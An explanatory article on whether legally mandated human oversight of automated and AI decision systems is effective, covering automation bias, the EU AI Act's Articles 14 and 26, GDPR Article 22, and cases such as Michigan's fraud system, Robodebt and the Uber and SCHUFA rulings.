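# Does legally required human oversight of AI systems work?

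## What a human overseer is supposed to do

Human oversight is the supervision of an AI system in use by people who can understand its outputs and intervene. Several laws now require it. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to build "high-risk" systems, such as those that help to decide on jobs, loans or public benefits, so that people can oversee them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts important decisions that a machine makes without meaningful human involvement. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa have similar but less specific rules (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*). Much of this law assumes that a person overseeing a machine will catch its errors, which automation researchers have had reasons to doubt for more than forty years.

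An overseer is a person who supervises an AI system, and a reviewer is an overseer who checks individual outputs before or after they take effect. For example, a caseworker in an unemployment office might see a claim with an algorithm's recommendation to stop the payments and demand money back because the claimant has hidden some earnings. Nothing happens until she approves or rejects the recommendation, which might be wrong because an employer's wage record never loaded.

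Four things now have to go right for the caseworker to stop an error. She has to notice that something is wrong, which means checking the file as well as the recommendation. She has to judge the discrepancy correctly, since a gap in someone's income record may be fraud, an honest mistake or a fault in the data. She needs the power to change the result, and she has to use it even when many other claims are waiting. If each step succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others, she stops about two errors in three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66), and the rest go through with her signature.

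Between late 2013 and mid-2015, Michigan used an automated system in place of caseworkers to detect unemployment fraud. It flagged 53,633 cases, and a state review of some of them found it wrong 93% of the time (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). The system sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many claimants never opened and, if no answer came, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, *Humans in the Loop*, 2023). Public records suggested that a fault in importing data often led to accusations based on incomplete information (Government Technology, *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*). Some mistakes were basic, such as finding fraud where the state had not overpaid the claimant and there could therefore be no fraud. These made up 5% of the fraud findings that the state had reversed by May 2017 (Michigan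 Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017).

Crootof and colleagues report that 44% of the fraud findings were wrong when a human reviewer took part. The comparison with unreviewed findings was not controlled, so the difference may reflect a benefit of human review or a different mix of cases. Either way, a 44% error rate is poor for a safeguard. After a class action, the state nevertheless agreed to involve a person in every fraud determination.

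### Basic terms

The caseworker is a human in the loop because no decision takes effect until she acts. If the system stopped payments by itself while she watched a dashboard and could step in, she would be a human on the loop. A wrong decision would then take effect if she did nothing, whereas in the loop her inaction blocks it. Crootof and colleagues use "in the loop" more broadly, for anyone involved in a particular decision, including people whom others would place "on" the loop and people whose involvement achieves nothing.

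Complacency means monitoring a system too little when it has usually been right. A caseworker is complacent if she finds no mistakes in her first five hundred claims and then stops opening the files. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output instead of relying on one's own check of the evidence. A caseworker shows this bias if she opens a file, sees a payslip that contradicts the recommendation, and approves the recommendation anyway because she assumes the computer has information she doesn't.

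Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. For example, a pilot with situation awareness sees the airspeed falling, understands that the wings are losing lift and expects the nose to drop. The out-of-the-loop effect is the loss of awareness and skill that makes people slow or unable to step in after automation has been doing the work. Drivers of partly automated cars are a familiar example, and they can have very little time to step in. Crootof and colleagues recount that US regulators found sixteen instances in which Tesla's Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact.

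### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, then a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic statement of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Bainbridge argued that designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave that same operator whatever they could not work out how to automate. The operator is left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks": watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

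Operators need practice to take over well from an automated system. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. Unused skills decay, so an expert who has spent years watching may be a novice again when an alarm sounds. The alarm means something unusual has happened, and handling it takes more skill than normal operation. Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a worry that the plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would never acquire them.

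To take over, a person also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" notes that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to act within seconds doesn't have time to do this.

Bainbridge drew on vigilance experiments published in 1950 to conclude that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. There is also a logical problem with what Bainbridge called the monitor's "impossible task". If designers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the decision, it is hard to see why human judgement would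 be good enough to overrule it.

Not all of this applies to a benefits office. Bainbridge's argument was supported by a handful of studies from control rooms and cockpits, where an operator may watch a dial that never moves, but a caseworker has to decide every claim. She can also telephone the employer and get evidence the algorithm never had, which makes the "impossible task" objection much weaker. The loss of practice does apply. If the algorithm settles the easy claims and passes on only the odd ones, she sees fewer ordinary claims to compare them with, and a new colleague may never learn to assess a claim unaided. Bainbridge's last irony also applies: the most reliable automation may need the greatest investment in training the people who oversee it.

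### Why laws put a person in the loop

Catching errors is only one reason to have a person oversee an AI system. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles that person can play, and they call the list illustrative. One person often fills several roles at once.

| Role | What the person is there for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixing factual errors, bias, or outputs that do not fit the individual case | A doctor adjusts a risk estimate that assumes blood transfusions, for a patient who refuses them |
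| Resilience | Taking over or stopping the system when it breaks down | A pilot takes the controls from a failing autopilot |
| Justificatory | Giving reasons that make a decision acceptable or open to challenge | An official explains a refusal of parole |
| Dignitary | Treating the affected person as a person and not as a data record | A judge, not a program, passes sentence |
| Accountability | Giving the law someone to hold responsible | A doctor keeps the final say over software that recommends a diagnosis |
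| Stand-in | Showing that somebody has done something about automation | A sign-off that only ticks a box |
| Friction | Slowing the system down | A trader must approve each high-speed trade |
| "Warm body" | Keeping a human job in existence | A driver stays in the cab of a self-driving truck |
| Interface | Helping people deal with the system | A clerk enters a customer's details and translates the result |

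What an overseer needs depends on the role. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who explains decisions must understand how the system reached them, but does not need the power to change them. Someone whose real function is to take the blame only needs to be present. Crootof and colleagues suspect that system designers will be reluctant to admit when this is the overseer's role.

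So oversight can serve one purpose and fail another. Our caseworker might listen patiently to every claimant and explain each refusal carefully, which serves dignity and justification, yet never reverse a wrong recommendation. Her presence could even make wrong decisions easier to accept. In a study that Crootof and colleagues cite, Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman found that people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI took part in it, though where the data came from mattered far more. Adding a human overseer might restore some of that perceived legitimacy even if the decision doesn't improve.

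People also confuse these purposes when they argue for oversight. Professionals who want to protect their jobs have a motive to say that they catch the machine's mistakes, and often they do catch some. But a legislator could also reduce mistakes by requiring a more accurate machine, an option that is easy to overlook when the argument is about human error correction. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state the overseer's role, because nobody can tell whether a person has succeeded in a role that was never defined. The AI Act partly does this. Article 14 says that oversight should aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A 2021 draft stated the same aim, which Crootof and colleagues read as a mixture of corrective and dignitary goals.

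### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, a team of computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and psychologists, proposed that an overseer is effective at reducing risk if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Later work has widely taken up their proposal.

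Causal power is the ability to change the system or its effects in a relevant way. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for software that ranks university applicants it may be enough that staff can disregard the ranking. A stop button that does not work is only a "pseudo-option", and so is an override that the organisation ignores by default. Epistemic access is knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. It covers the caseworker's first two steps, noticing and judging.

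Self-control means that the overseer can decide what to do and carry it through. Exhaustion and tedium remove it. Sterz and colleagues count oversight of a fleet of driverless cars as ineffective if the work is so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone affected. A racist who supervises university admissions might meet the other three conditions and use those abilities to do harm.

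Employers can distort the intentions of overseers who bear no ill will, and ill will is hopefully the rarer problem. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, gives Australia's Robodebt scheme as an example. Between 2016 and 2019, the scheme matched welfare recipients' reported income against tax data and sent them debt notices. According to the EDPS, staff could in theory override the notices, but management set volume targets and many employees processed the notices without proper review.

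The first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for an outcome, on the account that Sterz and colleagues adopt, so they summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment with a simulated drone that is consistent with the link between power and knowledge. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal connection between themselves and the crash, than participants who had one. This is evidence about how overseers feel, not about how many crashes they prevent.

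The conditions are useful for finding out why oversight fails, and employers can use them to design the overseer's job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops about such jobs, connects self-control with stimulating work and autonomy, and suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely. The categories can overlap. Sterz and colleagues say that when people become careless because a machine is reliable, this could count as either a lapse of self-control or a change of intentions. The EDPS restates the list but replaces self-control with "agency", the operator's ability to override the system when appropriate, which leaves out the problem of wandering attention.

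A larger difficulty is the word "sufficient". Sterz and colleagues say an overseer's knowledge is sufficient if it is enough to achieve the objectives. They keep the definition vague on purpose so that it fits many settings, and they leave open how much effectiveness a given setting requires. An inspector therefore cannot establish that a caseworker knows enough by looking at her training certificate, and has to look at what happens to the claims she handles.

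### Meaningful, effective, and better than nothing

Laws and guidelines use "meaningful" and "effective" oversight almost interchangeably, and Sterz and colleagues treat the two as synonyms. The EDPS separates them, though it says it is not offering a legal interpretation. Oversight is meaningful when the person is actively involved, is able to monitor the system in substance, and improves the quality of its decisions rather than performing a formality. It is effective when that involvement has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, such as preventing harm or making decisions fairer and more reliable.

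The two definitions overlap, since "improves the quality of decisions" is already a claim about results. It is still useful to distinguish the terms more sharply, using "meaningful" for what the person does and is able to do, and "effective" for the results. A caseworker who studies every file for twenty minutes and has full authority to reject the algorithm's output is meaningfully involved, but her oversight is not effective if the office makes as many wrong decisions as the algorithm would have made alone.

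Oversight works if outcomes are better with the overseer than without, counting the harm she does as well as the good. Suppose an algorithm gets 100 claims in 1,000 wrong and a caseworker corrects 40 of them. She reduces the number of errors only if she spoils fewer than 40 of the 900 claims the algorithm got right. In general, if *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs she corrects and *s* the share of right outputs she spoils, she reduces errors when *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *s*. A more accurate algorithm leaves her less room for mistakes of her own. If it gets only 10 claims wrong and she still corrects four in ten, she must spoil no more than 3 of the other 990 to reduce errors. When errors differ in seriousness, as a false accusation of fraud and a missed case of fraud surely do, the comparison has to weigh the harm as well as count the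 errors.

An auditor can quickly confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have taken a course on automation bias. Langer and colleagues warn that such checks risk assuming that oversight works. They describe a more demanding alternative, in which auditors watch overseers at work and record whether they detect bad outputs and override them correctly, but this costs far more.

The test suits overseers whose role is to correct errors, but it is little use for judging those who are there for the sake of dignity. Its result also depends on the system being overseen. If a system is wrong 93% of the time, almost any reviewer who reads the files will improve the results, but perhaps the office should not use the system at all.

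## What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Suppose a software company sells a tool that scores applicants' CVs, and a supermarket chain uses it to pick 20 of 400 applicants to interview for a store manager job. The software company is the provider, the chain is the deployer, and the overseer is a recruiter on the chain's staff who sees the ranking and decides whom to invite. Article 14 governs how the software company builds the tool, and Article 26 governs how the chain chooses and equips the recruiter. Neither article places a duty on the recruiter.

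### Which systems the duties cover

The duties apply only to high-risk systems. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that these make up 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift, or because Annex III to the Act lists its use. Annex III includes recruitment, and the Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software as an example.

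The supermarket chain might argue that its tool is low-risk because the recruiter makes the final choice. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) leave no room for this argument. Human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", in the wording that Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes. The law firm Arthur Cox summarises the reasoning: a person's involvement cannot change the purpose of the system or the area of its intended use. Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* applies the rule to a case much like this one, in which an HR manager signs off on the final hire and the ranking tool stays high-risk all the same. The rule makes sense. Without it, a company could escape the duty to make oversight effective by pointing to an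 overseer who approves everything. (Under the GDPR, by contrast, a person's involvement can decide whether a restriction applies at all.)

The guidelines were due in February 2026, but the Commission did not release a draft for consultation until 19 May (Duball 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). They were apparently still unfinished six months later, since Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), dated 12 November, calls them a draft. The final version will not be binding. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, though national regulators will probably follow the Commission.

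Human review can affect whether a system is classified as high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a system whose use appears in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of several conditions. One condition covers software that examines a finished human assessment and is not meant to replace or influence it "without proper human review". For example, a program might compare a teacher's marks with her usual pattern and flag the unusual ones. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can occur here too. The teacher may change a correct mark because the program flagged it. The provider also decides whether the exception applies, and no authority checks that decision beforehand. If the exception applies, the system is exempt from Article 14, including its warning about automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier propose requiring providers to address automation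 bias when they assess whether the exception applies.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. For the CV tool, a screen showing only names and scores would probably fall short, because the recruiter would have to look up each application to judge its score. Since people must be able to oversee the tool during use, the software company cannot satisfy paragraph 1 by having its own engineers check it before sale.

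Paragraph 2 sets the aim of reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both when the system is used as intended and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". It gives particular weight to risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, so the overseer is a backstop. With the CV tool, the obvious risk is discrimination, such as lower scores for women with the same experience as men. A foreseeable misuse might be a regional manager using hiring scores to decide which current employees to dismiss.

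This aim is narrower than good decision-making. If the tool ranks a weaker candidate above a stronger one for reasons unrelated to anyone's rights, the supermarket chain loses out, but Article 14 does not obviously cover that loss.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The software company might program the tool to send a rejection only after a person confirms it. It might instead write in the instructions that a recruiter should read thirty low-scoring applications a week, which adds one sentence to its manual but takes up several hours of the chain's staff time.

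Paragraph 4 lists five things that overseers must be "enabled" to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Point | What the overseer must be enabled to do | What this could mean for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance | The recruiter knows that the developers tested the tool mainly on office jobs, and she can see when scores for older applicants suddenly drop |
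| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to rely on the output too much | Training and the screen itself remind her that a high score can be wrong |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a score of 80 means a close match with the job advert, and not an 80% chance of doing the job well |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She invites the applicant in 150th place, whose score fell because of a gap for parental leave |
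| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | She stops the ranking halfway, and the remaining applications wait for a person to read them |

*Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) divides these abilities into understanding and acting. The list fits fairly well with Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight. Points (a) to (c) concern epistemic access, and (d) and (e) concern causal power. Point (b) also touches on self-control, but no point covers fitting intentions, even though an employer can easily undermine those by rewarding speed.

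Corrêa and colleagues observe that the Act does not define what people must oversee, which leaves open what the recruiter should look at. They connect this with the principle that oversight should be proportionate to each system. The omission matters a good deal for a ranking tool. A recruiter who carefully studies the top 20 applications might use every ability in the table and still miss all the discrimination. Anyone the tool wrongly marked down is among the other 380 applicants, so she will find them only if she checks those applications too.

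Paragraph 5 requires a check by a second person for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. It does not affect the CV tool.

### What the deployer must do

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support". At the supermarket chain, competence might mean knowing what a store manager does. A recruiter who needs her boss's signature to move anyone up the list arguably lacks authority. Support is the vaguest of the four requirements. If the chain gives her four hours to review all 400 applications, she has 36 seconds for each. That hardly seems like the necessary support, but the Act sets no minimum review time or maximum caseload.

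Under Article 26(1), the chain must also take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the tool according to the provider's instructions (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*). If it used a similar tool to rank its own employees for promotion, it would also have to inform them and their representatives beforehand (the European Commission's *Article 26*).

Corrêa and colleagues criticise this arrangement because the provider chooses the oversight measures while the deployer is a "mere executor" of them. The software company may know a lot about its tool but very little about a store in a town where half the applicants have foreign diplomas. The Act does not oblige the two companies to discuss such local conditions before the tool goes into use. Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after sale, so they can learn from deployers that the oversight is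 not working, but by then the tool has already ranked real applicants.

The same critics complain that Article 14 does not explicitly mention organisational measures, such as how a company arranges the overseer's work, and that too much of the burden may therefore fall on the individual. This is only partly fair, because Article 26 does require organisational measures, and it requires companies to support the overseer whatever the instructions contain. But if the instructions lack detail, following them will not achieve much.

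Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they use it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain financial systems (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*). The European Commission's *Recital 96* gives banks and insurers as examples of the last group. A public hospital that ranks CVs with an AI system would have to do the assessment, but a private supermarket chain using the same system would not, even though applicants have the same right to equal treatment at both.

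The hospital would have to describe how it uses the tool, whom the tool affects, how it could harm their rights, how people will oversee it, and what the hospital will do if things go wrong. It would then notify the regulator of the results (The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.27*). This could be useful because the regulator can compare the oversight the hospital describes with what recruiters actually do. But a hospital can describe its oversight truthfully and in detail without knowing whether that oversight catches any errors.

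The Act as adopted in 2024 sets the maximum fine for breaching the duties in Articles 14 and 26 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million. The higher maximum of €35 million or 7% applies to banned practices such as social scoring, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). National authorities will do much of the enforcement. In Germany, the Federal Network Agency will be the central body for supervision and complaints, and a separate regulator will cover banks and insurers.

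### What it means to "remain aware"

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It names only automation bias, in point (b). The Commission included the reference in its first draft in 2021. The European Parliament had warned that people may trust AI more than their own judgement, and had pointed to experiments, but the final recitals omit that explanation. Companies therefore know that overseers must be enabled to remain aware of the bias, but not what counts as enough awareness or how often an overseer may follow a wrong recommendation.

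Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty to display a notice. The software company would then print "AI can make mistakes" under every ranking, and the recruiter would probably stop noticing it within a week.

Their main criticism is that the duty falls on the wrong party, or on only one of the parties that should bear it. Research links automation bias to how the interface is designed and presents information, but also to tiredness, workload, task complexity, training, the social environment and whether people have to answer for the results. The software company controls the screen and the instructions, while the supermarket chain sets the recruiter's hours, her targets and how many applications she has to get through. Yet Article 14(4)(b) addresses the provider, and Article 26 does not mention automation bias.

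Laux and Ruschemeier try to close this gap by reading the two articles together. They argue that if legislators thought automation bias important enough to name in Article 14, the "competence, training and support" required by Article 26 should include some protection against it. Deployers would then have to enable awareness of automation bias wherever they control its causes. The argument is reasonable, but Laux and Ruschemeier claim only that this reading is possible and plausible. The chain's lawyers would surely point out that the drafters could have named automation bias in Article 26 and didn't.

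Enforcement is difficult even against the provider, because awareness is a state of mind. Courts do establish states of mind, such as criminal intent, but bias usually shows up only across many decisions. If the recruiter rejects one good applicant with a low score, she may have deferred to the tool or read the CV carefully and disliked it. An experiment could separate the two explanations, but Laux and Ruschemeier expect that re-creating the oversight process afterwards would usually cost too much. They think courts would rely on experts who review the conditions of the work, such as what the company told overseers about the bias and whether time stamps show that the recruiter decided too quickly to have read anything.

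The experts would also need to know which decisions were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from Langer, Baum and Schlicker in which a provider sets its own fairness threshold, requiring each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the tool fails the threshold. But inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and an overseer might reasonably conclude that the selection was fair. EU discrimination law does not require her to use the provider's threshold, and courts applying that law have so far relied more on context than on statistics. If people disagree about which decision is correct, it is very hard to prove that bias led her to make a mistake.

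Concentrating on one bias may also push companies towards the opposite error. A provider worried about fines could design the tool to make recruiters doubt its scores, and they might then reject sound recommendations. These worse decisions would harm both the chain and the applicants who lost out. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that legislators may have accepted this harm because they mind human errors less than errors in which a machine has in effect taken over the decision. That choice would be defensible, but the legislative history does not confirm that anyone made it.

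### Does "effectively" already demand results?

Laux and Ruschemeier themselves favour a stricter reading of Article 14. Because the article requires effective oversight, they argue, a provider cannot defend itself by saying that it supplied the warning and that the overseer's actual awareness depends on her employer. In their view, the requirement would be meaningless if nobody had to check whether a warning makes overseers more aware. They also conclude that if awareness does not reduce the bias, providers and deployers must adopt measures that do.

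The wording gives some support to both sides. Paragraph 1 requires that people *can* oversee the system effectively, and paragraph 4 that they are *enabled* to do certain things. These words suggest that people must have the opportunity to oversee the system, and it would be odd to fine a software company because one customer's recruiter didn't use that opportunity. But if trained people who try to oversee a system regularly fail, they cannot oversee it effectively.

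The most sensible interpretation is probably in between. The provider should be able to show that competent people, working in conditions it can reasonably expect, notice and stop the tool's harmful errors. It should not be responsible if a chain allows 36 seconds per application, because that is the chain's failure under Article 26. This interpretation would rule out the notice that nobody reads, unless the provider had evidence that the notice worked.

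Even so, the Act sets no minimum level of effectiveness for human oversight. Suppose the software company runs a trial in which recruiters notice four out of ten discriminatory rankings. One regulator might call this effective because it is better than nothing, while another might call it a failure because the recruiters missed most of the discrimination. Laux and Ruschemeier want technical standards to fill part of this gap by requiring companies to keep up with the latest research on how people work with AI. They focused on standards because, in 2025, they thought legislators were unlikely to amend the Act soon.

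### Where the law stands

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, which were originally due to begin in August 2026 and August 2027 (National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus seems to have left Article 14 unchanged. The online text in the European Commission's *Article 14* incorporates the Omnibus and labels new or amended passages, but Article 14 has no such label.

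Missing standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, according to the updated version of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The others were still in development. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin whether or not the standards are ready.

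Official guidance on Article 14 is also scarce. The May draft covers only which systems are high-risk. The Commission planned further guidelines for 2026 on the high-risk requirements and on the obligations of providers and deployers, along with a template for the impact assessment (*Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*). It appears not to have published final guidance on Article 14 by mid-November. The *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, gives companies more detail and is based on the 2024 text.

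Some systems may remain exempt from Article 14 for much longer. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, though a separate rule covers systems intended for public authorities. The software company could therefore launch its CV tool in November 2027, keep the design unchanged, and sell it to supermarkets without ever having to show that a recruiter can oversee it.

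## When a human's presence changes which rules apply: the GDPR and similar laws

Under the AI Act, a tool stays high-risk even if a person signs off on its output. By contrast, Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", so it may not apply if a person takes part in the decision. Organisations that want to avoid this restriction therefore have a reason to add a person, whether or not that person improves the decisions.

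### How Article 22 works

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people against decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Automatically stopping someone's benefit payments would also count, but recommending a pair of shoes normally wouldn't.

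The bank may still automate the decision if that is necessary for a contract with her, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she explicitly consents. When it relies on contract or consent, it must let her present her point of view, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene. It must also tell her that it makes automated decisions and give her meaningful information about the logic involved.

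Now suppose the bank hires a clerk to approve each of the software's decisions. At 15 seconds each, 1,000 applications a day take her a little over four hours. She has no time to read anything, so she agrees with the software every time and the applicants get the same answers as before. But if her clicks count as human involvement, the bank no longer needs consent or any other exception, and a rejected applicant loses her Article 22 right to have a person look again. She would be worse off than if the clerk had stayed at home. (Other parts of the GDPR would still apply, including her right to see her data and have mistakes in it corrected.)

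In *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), Ben Wagner called this kind of arrangement "quasi-automation", meaning an otherwise fully automated system in which people only approve outputs, without really examining them. He discussed self-driving cars, border searches based on airline passenger records, and content moderation on social media. He argued that the law tends to regulate either human decisions or machine decisions, and that a machine's decision approved by a person in this way can escape both sets of rules. His cases illustrate the gap, but they don't show how often organisations add reviewers to exploit it, and few companies would put that reason in writing.

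### How much involvement is enough?

Europe's data protection authorities warned in guidelines revised in February 2018 that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The involvement has to be more than a token gesture, and it has to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. That person should consider all the relevant data. Our clerk fails this test, so the bank's refusals would still count as solely automated.

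The guidelines do not bind courts, and they don't resolve the case of a loan officer who has full authority to reject the software's recommendations but has never done so. She may be approving them without real review, or the software may be good, and no one can tell which from her job description.

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola took the question to court in Amsterdam. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts because it suspected fraud. It said a specialist risk team had reviewed the cases, and in 2021 the district court accepted this. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, finding that human involvement in the decisions was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what knowledge and qualifications its reviewers had, and it had not heard the drivers' side before dismissing them.

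So Uber needed evidence of what the team did, not just a statement that it existed. A company that keeps no such evidence will struggle to provide it years later. By October 2023, an Amsterdam court had ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to explain the automated dismissals, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

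The Ola case involved less human activity. Ola deducted money from drivers' pay when its system classed a trip as invalid, and the district court found no sign that a person had taken part before the deduction. The Court of Appeal also required Ola to explain the fraud scores and earnings profiles it calculated for drivers and used in allocating trips. A driver can lose work because of a score without being told that a decision was made about him.

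The EU's Court of Justice dealt with scores more generally in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay loans and sells the results to lenders. A lender turned a woman down after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency how it had reached her score, and it gave her the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

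The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The judges were also worried that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA, which could, would have had no duty to. They also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so organisations must obey it even if nobody objects.

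This makes it much harder for a lender to avoid the rules by having a clerk sign off on each decision. If she nearly always follows the score, the important decision took place before the file reached her desk. But the Court did not define "strongly". A lender that departs from the score in one case in fifty presumably draws strongly on it, while one that departs in one case in five is harder to classify. Agreement is also weak evidence of dependence, since an applicant with three unpaid loans would get a low score from the software and a refusal from any sensible loan officer who had never seen the score.

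### The 2026 Uber fine

In August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers. The case began in 2020, when a French human rights association complained to the French regulator, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). The fine was the second-largest so far under the GDPR, according to Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

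Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems tracked how people drove and how customers rated them, and automatically deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings (PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026)). One ground for suspicion was taking an unnecessary detour to inflate the fare. Suspected fraud led to a temporary block, while persistently low ratings could end a driver's access permanently. Drivers could not earn anything through Uber while blocked.

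Uber says it will appeal. According to Reuters, the company says that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and leaves out the temporary suspensions. The regulator calculated the fine from Uber's turnover in 2025.

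The Dutch authority did not have to decide how much a reviewer must do, because it found a "complete absence of human intervention", in CNIL's summary. The €825 million fine is therefore of limited use in judging how the law treats rubber-stamping. That question may still come up on appeal, because Uber says people reviewed the permanent deactivations. The fine gives other platforms a strong reason to put a person in the process, but whether they choose a competent one with enough time will depend on how closely regulators look at what that person does.

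### Taking part in a decision and overseeing it

A person can be essential to a decision or oversee it, and can do either without the other. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) uses this difference to distinguish Article 22 of the GDPR from Article 14 of the AI Act, which concerns whether people can oversee a system effectively.

Baum and Laux describe the role of a human in the loop as constitutive, because the process cannot produce a decision without her, and that of a human on the loop as corrective. The two arrangements are next to each other on a well-known scale of automation levels. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves. At level 6, it carries out the suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. Baum and Laux argue that moving from level 5 to level 6 changes the person's role in kind, even though it may look like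 only a slight increase in automation.

They note that many people read Article 22 as demanding a constitutive role, because a decision is not "solely" automated if it needs a person. They treat the oversight that the AI Act requires as corrective, with the further demand that the person be prepared and genuinely able to intervene. The bank could satisfy one of these laws and not the other:

| Arrangement at the bank | The person's role | Article 22 of the GDPR | Article 14 of the AI Act |
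|---|---|---|---|
| Software refuses loans and nobody watches | None | Applies | No oversight |
| Software refuses loans unless a trained officer steps in within an hour | Corrective | Probably applies to every refusal she leaves alone | Could be effective |
| A clerk has to approve each refusal but never reads the file | Constitutive | Applies, under the authorities' guidelines | Ineffective |
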